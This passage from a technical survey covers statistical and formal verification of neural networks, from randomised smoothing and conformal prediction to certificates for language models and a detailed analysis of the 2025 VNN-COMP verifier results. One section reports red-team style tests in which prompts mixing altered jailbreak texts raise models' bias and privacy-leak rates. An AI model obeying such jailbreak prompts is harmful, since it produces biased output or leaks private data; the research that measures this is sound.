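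Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the L2 norm). Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 1/255 gives a distance of 0.22, so a radius of 1.16 covers the whole set X of the earlier ship example. On a photograph with 150,528 values, the same change gives a distance of about 1.5, which is outside that radius. Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs. According to their paper, no other certified defence had been shown to be feasible on ImageNet at that time.

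The tester has to estimate p_A by sampling. If f classifies all 1,000 noisy copies as "ship", the lower limit on p_A is 0.997 at 95 per cent confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.37. If it does the same for 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 2.01. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p_A, but it makes the copies harder to classify, which tends to lower p_A.

The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g, not the original f. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) also describes it as a probabilistic guarantee about the smoothed classifier. Deploying g means running f many times for each answer. If a developer certifies g but deploys f to save computing time, an attacker may find an image within the radius that f misclassifies. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later variants that cover regions of other shapes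 and mentions a series of negative results about smoothing.

### Conformal prediction

Counting records each sample only as a success or a failure, whereas conformal prediction, also called conformal inference, gives each sample a numerical score, so it can produce a range for the network's output. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) credits Hashemi and colleagues with combining conformal prediction with methods that compute a network's possible outputs. Hashemi is also a developer of NNV, a verifier that normally computes sound output ranges from star sets. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a conformal mode for problems where sound analysis is intractable.

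For the ship photograph, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 999 images at random from X. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each image a score, the largest value of y_j − y_ship over the nine other classes. A negative score means that the network answers "ship".
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 990th. Suppose it is −0.8.

A new image drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. With a probability of at least 990/1,000, its score is therefore no higher than −0.8, which means that "ship" leads by at least 0.8. In general, with n calibration samples and the k-th lowest score s_k as the threshold, the coverage statement is

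P(new score ≤ s_k) ≥ k/(n + 1).

It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the structure of the network.

The same calculation can cover many outputs together. The tester first uses a separate sample to guess a centre c_j and a half-width r_j for each output y_j. The score of a calibration image is then the largest value of |y_j − c_j| / r_j over all outputs. Multiplying every half-width by the threshold gives a box that contains all the outputs with the stated probability. The single score matters because, if each of a thousand outputs had its own 99 per cent guarantee, at least one could fail on almost every image. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) is about the robustness of segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image and so have many thousands of outputs.

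The coverage of 99 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the tester could have drawn, and some sets give less. In the ship example, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the set drawn gives at least 98.4 per cent. Using the highest of the 999 scores as the threshold raises this minimum to 99.7 per cent, the same guarantee as about 1,000 samples without a failure. A counterexample may still exist when a verifier returns "unsat" on this basis, so such results are awkward to score against proofs.

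### Estimating robustness from a fitted curve

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) estimates probabilistic local robustness, the share of inputs within a distance ε of an original input that get the same answer. It tries to estimate rare failures from fewer samples by assuming a shape for the distribution. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) adapted it to text in *Towards Robust LLMs*, later retitled *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*.

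RoMA draws random variations of an input and records the network's confidence in its second choice, which shows how close the network is to changing its answer. A statistical test checks whether these values follow a bell curve. If they don't, RoMA applies a standard transformation and tests again. It then uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the answer would change. For example, if the values average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the answer changes at 0.5, that threshold is five standard deviations above the average, and the curve gives a failure rate of about one in 3.5 million. Supporting such a low rate by counting failures would take about ten million samples with no failures, so RoMA's estimate depends on the curve being right far beyond the observed values.

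Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with Exact Count, a method that divides the input region into parts and calculates the exact share that violates the property. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six small networks, and RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact figures on all six. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, while Exact Count took between three and a half minutes and just over an hour. On five ACAS Xu networks, Exact Count did not finish within 24 hours. RoMA took at most 16 minutes on each and estimated that 97.2 to 99.2 per cent of inputs satisfied the property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory, but there were no exact figures to check these estimates against. Reluplex refuted the same property on 35 networks, and RoMA adds an estimate of how much of the input region violates it. But an error of one percentage point is too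 large for judging failures that should occur less than once in a thousand cases.

The language experiments used two versions of BERT, a transformer with 110 million parameters, trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. One was the best version saved during training and the other was the last. BERT is about 1,400 times the size of the larger vision transformer in the competition, but these versions only classify text. The test set had 1,821 sentences. For each sentence, the team created up to 1,000 variants by replacing words with others of similar meaning, and in a second experiment it changed single letters.

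| Measurement | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to similar words | 97.18% | 96.60% |
| Sentences whose values followed a bell curve | 81.60% | 75.07% |
| Robustness to typing errors, from 500 sentences | 94.44% | 93.94% |
| Robustness to typing errors, all possible cases | 94.61% | 93.84% |

The test on similar words took less than 36 minutes for the full set. But the bell curve fitted only about four fifths of the sentences, and it did not fit the typing errors even after the transformation. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not carry over to other inputs in that case. They instead checked every possible single-letter change, which took 10 to 11 hours and gave almost the same average as the sample. Testing every change in this small set gives an exact answer without a statistical assumption.

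### Certificates over prompts

While RoMA varies one sentence at a time, a group around Isha Chaudhary and Gagandeep Singh at the University of Illinois certifies language models over distributions of whole prompts, using Clopper–Pearson limits. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) takes its prompts from a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between named things. A program picks a random chain of links, such as one between a drug and two diseases, and turns it into a question. It adds the texts needed to answer, mixes in misleading ones and may shuffle the order. An answer counts as correct if it contains any accepted name for the last item in the chain. Larger models did better, and misleading or shuffled text lowered the results. The group published a revised version as *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*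 (2026).

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, studied bias by giving a model prompts that differed only in a demographic group, such as requests to complete a sentence about a man or a woman in a certain profession. A program added the same random opening to every prompt in the set, and a bias detector compared the answers. Some openings combined instructions from several known jailbreaks, which are texts written to get around a model's safety training, with a few words changed at random. Each certificate used 50 samples at 95 per cent confidence and took one to two minutes on models that respond reasonably fast. The table gives the share of unbiased results for five of the nine models, averaged over 250 sets of prompts about professions.

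| Model | No opening | Fixed jailbreak | Random mixtures, average limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% |

GPT-4 appeared almost free of bias in both ordinary tests, but the tests with random mixtures revealed a weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lower limit of 92 per cent is close to the maximum of 93 per cent, which a model gets when none of its 50 samples fails. The test therefore cannot rank models that rarely fail.

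The confidence level does not account for the detector's errors. The certificates bound how often the detector finds bias, but the detector agreed with human judgement in 76 per cent of cases, so the rate that people would find may be quite different. The same problem affects any certificate that relies on a program to judge the answers.

Sampling is better suited to showing that a model is unsafe, because common failures appear quickly. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tests whole conversations by linking harmful questions of similar meaning in a graph and asking them along random paths. For the worst model, the certified lower limit on the risk reached 70 per cent. *Lumos*, by Chaudhary and colleagues, presents a programming language for defining such distributions of prompts. In one test, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 had, with 95 per cent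 confidence, at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing a private email address under adversarial prompts.

A safety guarantee for single answers weakens over a conversation. If each answer is safe with a probability of at least 0.997, whatever came before it, 100 answers are all safe with a probability of at least 0.74. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on this exponential decline by grouping the states of a conversation and bounding the moves between groups.

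### Attackers and rare failures

An attacker searches for failures instead of drawing inputs at random. If up to 0.3 per cent of the images around the ship photograph are misclassified, the number of storable counterexamples may still have 1,464 digits, and an attack such as PGD has to find only one. Rare failures can also occur in ordinary use. With a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, a service that answers a million prompts a day would fail on 3,000 of them.

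Randomised smoothing's guarantee holds even when an attacker chooses the image, provided it is within the certified radius, because the defender draws the noise. The remaining risk is that the tester overestimated p_A, the probability that the classifier returns the top class under noise. The guarantees from conformal prediction and failure counting cover only inputs drawn from the tested distribution, not inputs chosen by an attacker. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* offers bounds that hold against attackers, but they only address whether a model produces text outside its intended subject.

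Even without an attacker, a change in the questions can invalidate the estimate. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested systems in which a model states its confidence in each answer and hands over the question if that confidence is below a threshold. The error rate on the questions it kept was meant to be at most 20 per cent. Where the Clopper–Pearson method certified a threshold, the error rate on new questions from the same data set was between 8.1 and 14.2 per cent. But when the researchers chose a threshold on ARC, a set of science questions, and applied it to TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, all five models exceeded the limit before recalibration. Qwen2.5-14B exceeded it by 1.3 percentage points and Llama3.1-8B by 29.6, which means Llama answered nearly half of the questions it kept incorrectly.

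Supporters of certification can reply that a benchmark score has the same weakness and gives less information. A score of 99.8 per cent describes a fixed list of prompts, some of which the model may have seen in training. A certificate comes with a rule for drawing new prompts, a number of samples and a limit on the error due to chance. The reply is sound, but most of the advantage comes from defining the distribution of prompts. The Clopper–Pearson formula would work equally well on a benchmark whose questions were a random sample from a known source, and an ordinary benchmark could have included the altered jailbreaks that exposed GPT-4's weakness. Defining the distribution does let critics who think the prompts are too easy test their objection, by writing a rule that produces harder ones and running the certification again.

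## How the verification tools compared in 2025

Tools that look for proofs are easier to compare than certificates over prompts, because VNN-COMP runs them all on the same problems. The 2025 competition ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. An eighth team withdrew during the evaluation.

### Rules and scoring

The organisers ran every tool on rented Amazon servers. Each team could choose from three types of machine that cost the same. Four teams chose a type with a GPU, 32 virtual processors and 128 gigabytes of memory. The other three chose a type with no GPU but twice as many processors and twice the memory.

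The tool teams also chose the benchmarks. According to the VNN-COMP website, each team had one vote. The 16 benchmarks that at least half the teams supported formed the regular track, which decides the official ranking. The other nine formed the extended track.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong one, and scores zero if it gives no answer. The 2025 competition gave no bonus for speed, unlike earlier ones. On the first ACAS Xu problem, nnenum took 1.4 seconds, α,β-CROWN 8.5 and NeuralSAT 18.1, and all three received 10 points.

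The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark:

score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the best tool's points).

On NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems, α,β-CROWN earned 1,940 points and NeuralSAT 1,200, so their scores were 100 and 61.9. A tool's final score is the sum of its scores on the 16 regular benchmarks, with a maximum of 1,600.

Without this rescaling, safeNLP, the sentence-classification benchmark, would dominate the result because it had 1,080 of the regular track's 2,699 instances. After rescaling, it counts as much as cersyve, a 12-instance benchmark on safety certificates for controllers.

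Rescaling also makes the effect of a mistake depend on the size of the benchmark. CORA solved 11 of the 12 cersyve instances and got the other one wrong, which gave it 110 − 150 = −40 points. The organisers count a negative total as zero, so this one mistake reduced CORA's cersyve score to zero. A single mistake on safeNLP lowered its score there by only 1.4.

The table follows the tool descriptions and results in Kaulen and colleagues. The last column counts correct answers in the regular track.

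| Tool | Method | Guarantee | Networks handled | Machine | Outside licence | Score | Instances decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | Proof, complete for ReLU networks | Convolutional, residual, recurrent, transformers | GPU | Gurobi, for some benchmarks | 1566.9 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning with bounds | Proof | Fully connected, convolutional, residual, transformers | GPU | Gurobi | 1430.2 | 2,437 |
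| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | Proof, complete for ReLU networks | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformers | CPU | Closed-source licence from CEA | 1228.4 | 2,092 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting, input refinement | Proof | Fully connected, convolutional, controllers | GPU | MATLAB | 987.2 | 1,872 |
| NNV | Star sets | Proof, or probabilistic in one mode | Convolutional, recurrent, segmentation, controllers | GPU | MATLAB | 796.4 | 1,101 |
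| nnenum | Star sets, with coarser bounds first | Proof, complete for ReLU networks | ReLU networks, including convolutional | CPU | None (Gurobi optional) | 740.3 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and local search | Counterexamples only; no proof behind "unsat" | Any, as a black box | CPU | None | 593.3 | 1,439 |

NNV came fifth on score but decided the fewest instances, because it solved only 348 of the 1,080 in safeNLP. Without safeNLP, ranking the tools by number of instances decided gives the same order as the official ranking.

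PyRAT came third without using a GPU. Licensing also affects who can use these tools, because Gurobi and MATLAB are commercial products. MATLAB users can run the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, through an interface available since the first MATLAB release of 2026. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* gives a worked example.

### Clause learning

NeuralSAT adapts the method of SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. It represents each ReLU's state as a logical variable that is true if the neuron is active. The search assigns these variables one at a time, and after each assignment a second component computes bounds to check whether a counterexample could still exist. If none can, the search has reached a conflict.

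When a set of choices leads to a conflict, plain branch and bound closes that part of the search. Clause learning also identifies which choices caused the conflict and records a rule, called a clause, that forbids that combination throughout the search.

Take the small network from before with its third neuron, whose input is x1 + 0.5. If the first two neurons are active, x1 is at least 0, so the third neuron cannot be inactive. The clause is

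(neuron 1 inactive) or (neuron 2 inactive) or (neuron 3 active).

If the search had also fixed ten other neurons when it reached this conflict, the clause would hold for all 1,024 combinations of their states, because it doesn't include them. Whenever the search fixes neurons 1 and 2 as active again, it can set neuron 3 to active without computing any bounds.

Shorter clauses help more. A clause with three neurons excludes an eighth of all combinations, but one with 50 neurons excludes so few that the search may never use it again.

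The networks in the SAT ReLU benchmark encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much as the proof that verification is NP-complete does. This seems ideal for testing clause learning, but NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN and CORA each decided all 100 instances, so the results don't show that clause learning gives NeuralSAT an advantage.

### Zonotopes

PyRAT and CORA calculate a region that contains every possible output, then check whether any point in it violates the property. They represent the region as a zonotope, in which each quantity is a fixed number plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. DeepT also uses zonotopes to verify transformers.

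Linear layers keep this form exactly, but an unstable ReLU does not. The method encloses it in a band between two parallel lines and adds a new variable for the position within the band. For an input z between −2 and 2, this gives

ReLU(z) = 0.5·z + 0.5 + 0.5·e.

In the small network with two neurons, the x2 terms cancel and the output becomes

f = x1 + 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2,

which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is the same as CROWN's, and it is again too loose to prove f < 2.5. The lower limit is worse. The true minimum is 0, and CROWN finds it by using a flat lower line, but the two sides of a zonotope's band have to be parallel.

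In return, a single pass through the network gives a formula for the output in terms of the inputs. CORA uses such formulas to narrow down where a counterexample could be. In the example, a counterexample needs f ≥ 2.5. The two e terms add at most 1, so x1 must be at least 0.5, and CORA can discard the three quarters of the inputs where x1 is smaller.

On the remaining inputs, y1 and y2 lie between −0.5 and 2. The bands are now narrower:

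ReLU(z) = 0.8·z + 0.2 + 0.2·e.

The new formula for the output is 1.6·x1 + 0.4 + 0.2·e1 + 0.2·e2, which is at most 2.4. This proves the property in two passes, without splitting the problem. When the refinement makes too little progress, CORA also splits inputs and neurons.

PyRAT supports several variants of zonotopes and picks one to suit the problem. Its developers say its bounds account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

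### Star sets

A star set is a zonotope whose variables must also satisfy a list of linear constraints, so it can describe shapes that no zonotope can, such as a triangle. A verifier can therefore pass a star set through a ReLU without any error.

In the small network, the initial set is the square of all allowed inputs. At the first ReLU, the method splits the square along the line x1 + x2 = 0 into one set for each state of the neuron. At the second ReLU, it splits each of these along x1 − x2 = 0, which gives four triangles. On each triangle, f has an exact linear formula. When both neurons are active, for example, f is 2·x1 and ranges from 0 to 2.

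The four triangles together give the exact set of outputs, so if a property fails, NNV can return every input that breaks it, not just one example. An engineer could use this to see which combinations of speed and angle a controller handles badly. But each unstable neuron can double the number of sets, as in the case splitting of 2017, and NNV has to solve linear programs to find the limits of each set.

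Both tools also have approximate versions that avoid this growth by keeping a single set and enclosing each unstable ReLU in the triangle that linear programs use. nnenum starts with coarse, fast descriptions, including zonotopes, and switches to more exact ones only where the coarse ones fail.

NNV tests random inputs for counterexamples before it calculates any sets. It tries 100 of them, according to the *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP* page of its documentation. If counterexamples fill one per cent of the allowed region, 100 random inputs have a 63 per cent chance of including one. If counterexamples fill a millionth of the region, the chance is 0.01 per cent. In the regular track, NNV found 354 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,082.

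### Sampling search

SobolBox runs the network on sample points without analysing its layers. The points come from a Sobol sequence, which covers a region more evenly than random points do. SobolBox then searches near the points with the highest and lowest outputs for more extreme values. If the resulting range satisfies the property, it returns "unsat".

On the small network, this search would probably find the true range of 0 to 2 and give the right answer. However, it could miss a narrow peak between the sampled points. This risk grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each input's range is split in half, sampling one point from each combination of halves takes four points for two inputs and 2^100 points for 100 inputs.

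SobolBox solved all 32 instances of TLL Verify Bench, whose networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. It also solved all 60 instances of LinearizeNN, whose networks have four inputs. On SAT ReLU, whose networks have up to 100 inputs, it got only 10 of 100 instances right.

### Strengths and weaknesses

The table shows the percentage of instances that each tool solved on seven regular benchmarks. A dash means that a tool has no result.

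| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | nnenum | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 100 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 59.1 | 100 | 86.6 |
| SAT ReLU | 2 to 100 | 100 | 100 | 59.0 | 100 | 18.0 | 44.0 | 10.0 |
| NN4Sys | 1 to 308 | 100 | 61.9 | 20.6 | – | 8.8 | 11.3 | 55.2 |
| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 42.2 | 12.8 | – |
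| Malware detection | about 4,000 | 100 | 97.3 | 92.7 | 64.7 | 35.3 | 91.3 | – |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 100 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 51.0 | – |

nnenum's results vary widely. It solved all of ACAS Xu but only 12.8 per cent of the CORA benchmark, which might suggest that it cannot handle networks with hundreds of inputs. The separate counts of proofs and counterexamples point to a different cause. On the CORA benchmark nnenum proved 19 properties, only three fewer than α,β-CROWN. But it found four counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 131. Most of this benchmark consists of false properties, so a tool that is poor at finding counterexamples gets a low score even if its proofs are nearly as good as the winner's.

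The tools had the opposite weakness on TLL Verify Bench. nnenum found all 17 counterexamples but proved only one of the 15 true properties, and NNV proved none. An exact method must follow every set to the end to prove a property, but needs only a single bad input to refute one.

The gap between first and second place was largest on the NN4Sys benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties and NeuralSAT proved 120. The benchmark's networks replace parts of a database or a video-streaming service. One kind, a learned index, predicts where a record is stored, and the property limits the error of that prediction. Another kind estimates how many records match a query, and some of its properties compare two inputs, because a larger input should never give a smaller estimate. Some of the gap may come from which networks each tool can process, rather than from the strength of its bounds. The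 networks for estimates and video streaming have an unusual internal structure, and a tool that can't process a network can't prove any property of it.

PyRAT performs the most consistently across benchmarks of the tools below the top two. Its main weakness is in SAT ReLU, where it proved only 9 of the 50 true properties. CORA does well on small networks but poorly on deep image classifiers, where it found a few counterexamples and no proofs. It also solved only 2.7 per cent of the ReLUSplitter instances, where most of the networks have artificially unstable neurons. Both results would fit a method whose bounds loosen quickly as the number of unstable neurons grows.

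NNV has the highest score on CIFAR-100, with 190 of 200 instances reported as proved. These answers probably come from its probabilistic mode, and some of them are wrong. They also lower the other tools' scores, because each tool is scored relative to the best result. α,β-CROWN received 67.9 there and would have received 100 without NNV. Kaulen and colleagues also give a second set of scores, which accepts counterexamples that miss by a tiny rounding error. In this set, NNV's CIFAR-100 score falls to zero, nnenum overtakes it, and α,β-CROWN reaches the maximum of 1,600.

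### How the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking

Second place depended on which benchmarks the teams voted into the regular track. NeuralSAT entered all 16 of these but has results on only two of the nine extended benchmarks. PyRAT has results on seven. Adding up the scores from both tracks gives this order:

| Tool | Regular track | Extended track | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 885.9 | 2452.8 |
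| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 507.4 | 1735.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 126.8 | 1557.0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 3.5 | 990.7 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 134.9 | 931.3 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 97.3 | 837.6 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 90.5 | 683.8 |

PyRAT overtakes NeuralSAT in the combined order because it covers more kinds of network. That order is not necessarily fairer, because NeuralSAT's team knew that only the regular track would count towards the ranking and may have seen little reason to prepare for the rest.

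A tool scores zero on any benchmark it doesn't enter, which helped NNV finish ahead of nnenum. NNV averaged 53 points on the 15 regular benchmarks it entered, while nnenum averaged 67 on 11. For someone with an ordinary ReLU network, nnenum's average may be more informative than its rank.

Members of competing teams also proposed at least 12 of the 25 benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven, four of them in the regular track (NN4Sys, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and SoundnessBench). Without these four, α,β-CROWN would score 1,199.0 out of a possible 1,200 and NeuralSAT 1,178.0, reducing the winner's lead from 137 points to 21.

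Several of the difficult benchmarks came from the team with the strongest tool, and the team may have written them to suit it. The CIFAR-100 networks do favour the tool, since their training used CROWN bounds, but the team also left out every image that plain CROWN could prove. Only difficult benchmarks can show a lead, and many of the others have become too easy to separate the best tools. On seven of the 16 benchmarks, at least three tools solved every instance.

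α,β-CROWN came first on all five of the rival teams' benchmarks. It won outright on the CORA benchmark, VGGNet16 and ReLUSplitter, and tied for first with other tools on cGAN and LinearizeNN.

The event's two general chairs, Taylor Johnson and Stanley Bak, also work on competing tools, NNV and nnenum. The organisers publish the benchmarks, result files and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the scores.

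### Tuning for each benchmark

Teams know the networks in advance and can adjust their tools to each benchmark, but they don't know the exact test instances, which the organisers generate from a random seed. NNV's developers say they tailor their approach to the benchmark, and PyRAT's developers choose among several modes. The scores therefore show how each tool performs when its own developers configure it. Someone with a new network and no experience of the settings may get worse results.

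NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning and ran with the same settings throughout. If so, its second place is a better guide to what a new user can expect than the tuned tools' scores are. Kaulen and colleagues list reducing tuning as one idea for future competitions.

The tools also differ in how much work went into them. α,β-CROWN had a team of eight in 2025, and its development began in 2020, according to Illinois ECE's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. SobolBox had one developer. A low rank may reflect missing support for some layer types more than a weakness in the basic method.

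### Combining tools

For a user who can run several tools, a tool's rank matters less than whether it solves problems that the others cannot. α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, so all the other tools together could have added at most 124, or 4.6 per cent of the total. Of these, 71 are in CIFAR-100, 27 in the CORA benchmark, 25 in TinyImageNet and one in MetaRoom.

Combining tools could help the lower-ranked ones much more. If nnenum had first run an attack that found the same 131 counterexamples as α,β-CROWN on the CORA benchmark, its 19 proofs would have brought it to 150 of 180 instances, or 83 per cent instead of 12.8, close to the winner's 85. For users without a GPU or a commercial licence, a good attack followed by nnenum could be a reasonable choice on networks of this kind.

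### Marabou and the 2026 competition

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not compete in 2025, so the ranking does not compare it with the seven tools that did. Its developers contributed a benchmark in which one network slants a handwritten digit and a second network classifies the result. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 72 instances. Researchers still use Marabou to test new ideas, as Davis and colleagues did with lookahead branching in 2026.

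The next competition took place in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced procedures similar to those of the previous two years. Ladner and colleagues, who report the results, describe the same basic arrangement, in which the organisers ran every tool on Amazon's servers with settings its developers had supplied, so the competition still partly measured tuning.

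## How far a verifier's answer can be trusted

For most instances in the competition, nobody knows the right answer in advance. The organisers treat "unsat" as correct unless some tool returns a working counterexample. An incorrect "unsat" that no other tool refutes therefore earns full points, and any count of wrong answers is probably too low.

A false "unsat" can come from a bug in the verifier, from rounding error in its arithmetic, or from a method that doesn't produce proofs. All three problems arise in the 2025 results.

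### Rounding error

Neural networks usually run on single-precision numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. A very simple function shows what can go wrong:

f(x) = (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000.

Suppose f(x) = x + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic f(x) = x, so f(x) is at least 0.5 whenever x is between 0.6 and 1. But single-precision numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so a computer that first adds x to 100 million gets 100 million back, and returns 0. If it subtracts the two large numbers first, it returns x. Whether the property holds therefore depends on the order of the operations.

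Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and the error is usually much smaller. Single-precision numbers between 8 and 16 are about a millionth apart, so two class scores near 10 can easily be off by that much. This matters only when the scores are almost equal, but an attack that stops as soon as another class overtakes the correct one tends to return an input with almost equal scores.

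In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property being verified on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not seen in earlier competitions.

A verifier can protect its proofs from rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the range always contains the exact value. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of soundness, but their 2026 description limits the claim to ordinary processors. That year they entered PyRAT on a machine with a GPU, after using one without a GPU in 2025.

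### Two counts of wrong answers

In the official 2025 count, a counterexample is valid only if it breaks the property when the organisers run it. In the second count, counterexamples that miss by up to 0.000001 are also valid. The table gives the number of wrong answers in the regular track.

| Tool | Official count | With tolerance | Where the extra errors are |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
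| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | – |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | – |

The tools' answers are the same in both columns. The tolerance only lets more counterexamples count against an "unsat".

For safeNLP, the official results list 795 correct "unsat" answers from SobolBox and 647 correct counterexamples from α,β-CROWN. These add up to 1,442 correct answers for 1,080 instances, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 362 instances and both received points. Four other tools found between 636 and 647 counterexamples. SobolBox's official total of 21 errors on safeNLP is therefore far too low, and the 403 in the other count is more believable.

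A tolerance can also produce false counterexamples. Suppose x runs from 0 to 1, f(x) = x, and the property is "f(x) never exceeds 1". The property is true, but a check with a tolerance of a millionth accepts the input 1.0000005 as within range, and f(x) exceeds 1 there.

PyRAT's two errors may be of this kind. Both are in MetaRoom, where the camera may move by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, so some pixel ranges may be narrow enough for a millionth to matter. However, three other tools each reported five counterexamples in MetaRoom and PyRAT reported only three, so the two errors could also be false proofs.

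Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers run the network on it using a CPU and fixed software versions. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample refutes every tool that answered "unsat". If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points but the other tools lose nothing, so contradictory answers can both earn points. The fixed setup makes the verdict repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the run still contains rounding error, so it cannot establish what exact arithmetic would give.

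### "Unsat" without a proof

On CIFAR-100, NNV answered "unsat" on 190 of the 200 instances and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples on 29. These add up to 219, so the tools contradicted each other on at least 19 instances.

NNV has 19 errors in the count with tolerance. It follows that all ten instances NNV left unanswered had counterexamples, and that it answered "unsat" on all 171 instances for which no tool had an accepted counterexample. α,β-CROWN could prove only 100 of those 171.

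Kaulen and colleagues don't say which of NNV's methods produced these answers, but they most likely came from its conformal mode, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV's star sets are unlikely to have produced 190 proofs on CIFAR-100, because NNV proved nothing on TinyImageNet, whose network has a similar size and design.

If NNV's 19 errors came from results with only conformal guarantees, they may not be bugs, because a conformal guarantee does not rule out counterexamples. The competition's format has no separate answer for "probably true", so these results would have looked the same as proofs.

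Every other tool's official score on CIFAR-100 is relative to NNV's 1,900 points. With the tolerance, NNV's total becomes 1,710 − 2,850 = −1,140, and scores are relative to α,β-CROWN's 1,290 points instead.

| Tool | Official CIFAR-100 score | Score with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| NNV | 100 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 67.9 | 100 |
| PyRAT | 45.3 | 66.7 |
| NeuralSAT | 27.4 | 40.3 |
| CORA | 5.3 | 7.8 |

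NNV reported proving 71 of the 72 properties in YOLO, an object-detection benchmark in the extended track, while α,β-CROWN proved 61. No tool found a counterexample on YOLO, so the competition could not have detected a false proof.

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing gains points on average only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right, or about 94 per cent. NNV was right at most 171 times out of 190 on CIFAR-100, or 90 per cent, so it would have lost points overall if the official rules had detected its errors.

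SobolBox also answers "unsat" without a proof, but it now does so less often. Its credited "unsat" answers fell from 1,122 in 2025 to 204 in 2026, and its wrong answers fell from 55 to 2. For problems with binary inputs and outputs, it now has a search mode that never answers "unsat".

### Problems with known answers

A benchmark whose answers are known in advance can expose a false proof even if no tool finds a counterexample. Edoardo Manino built SAT ReLU for this purpose. Its networks encode 100 formulas, of which 50 are satisfiable. In 2025 SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers on it, and the other six tools gave none. The networks have only one hidden layer, so the benchmark cannot reveal bugs in how tools handle convolutions or attention.

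*SoundnessBench* covers more kinds of network, including vision transformers. Each network is trained to get certain preselected inputs wrong but to be correct and robust on most others, so attacks such as PGD have little to guide them towards the planted counterexamples. The full collection has 26 networks and 206 planted counterexamples. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

The 2025 competition used a smaller version with 50 instances, all of which had counterexamples. Three tools have results on it:

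| Tool | Counterexamples found | "Unsat" answers, all wrong | Official score | Score with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 84 | 0 |
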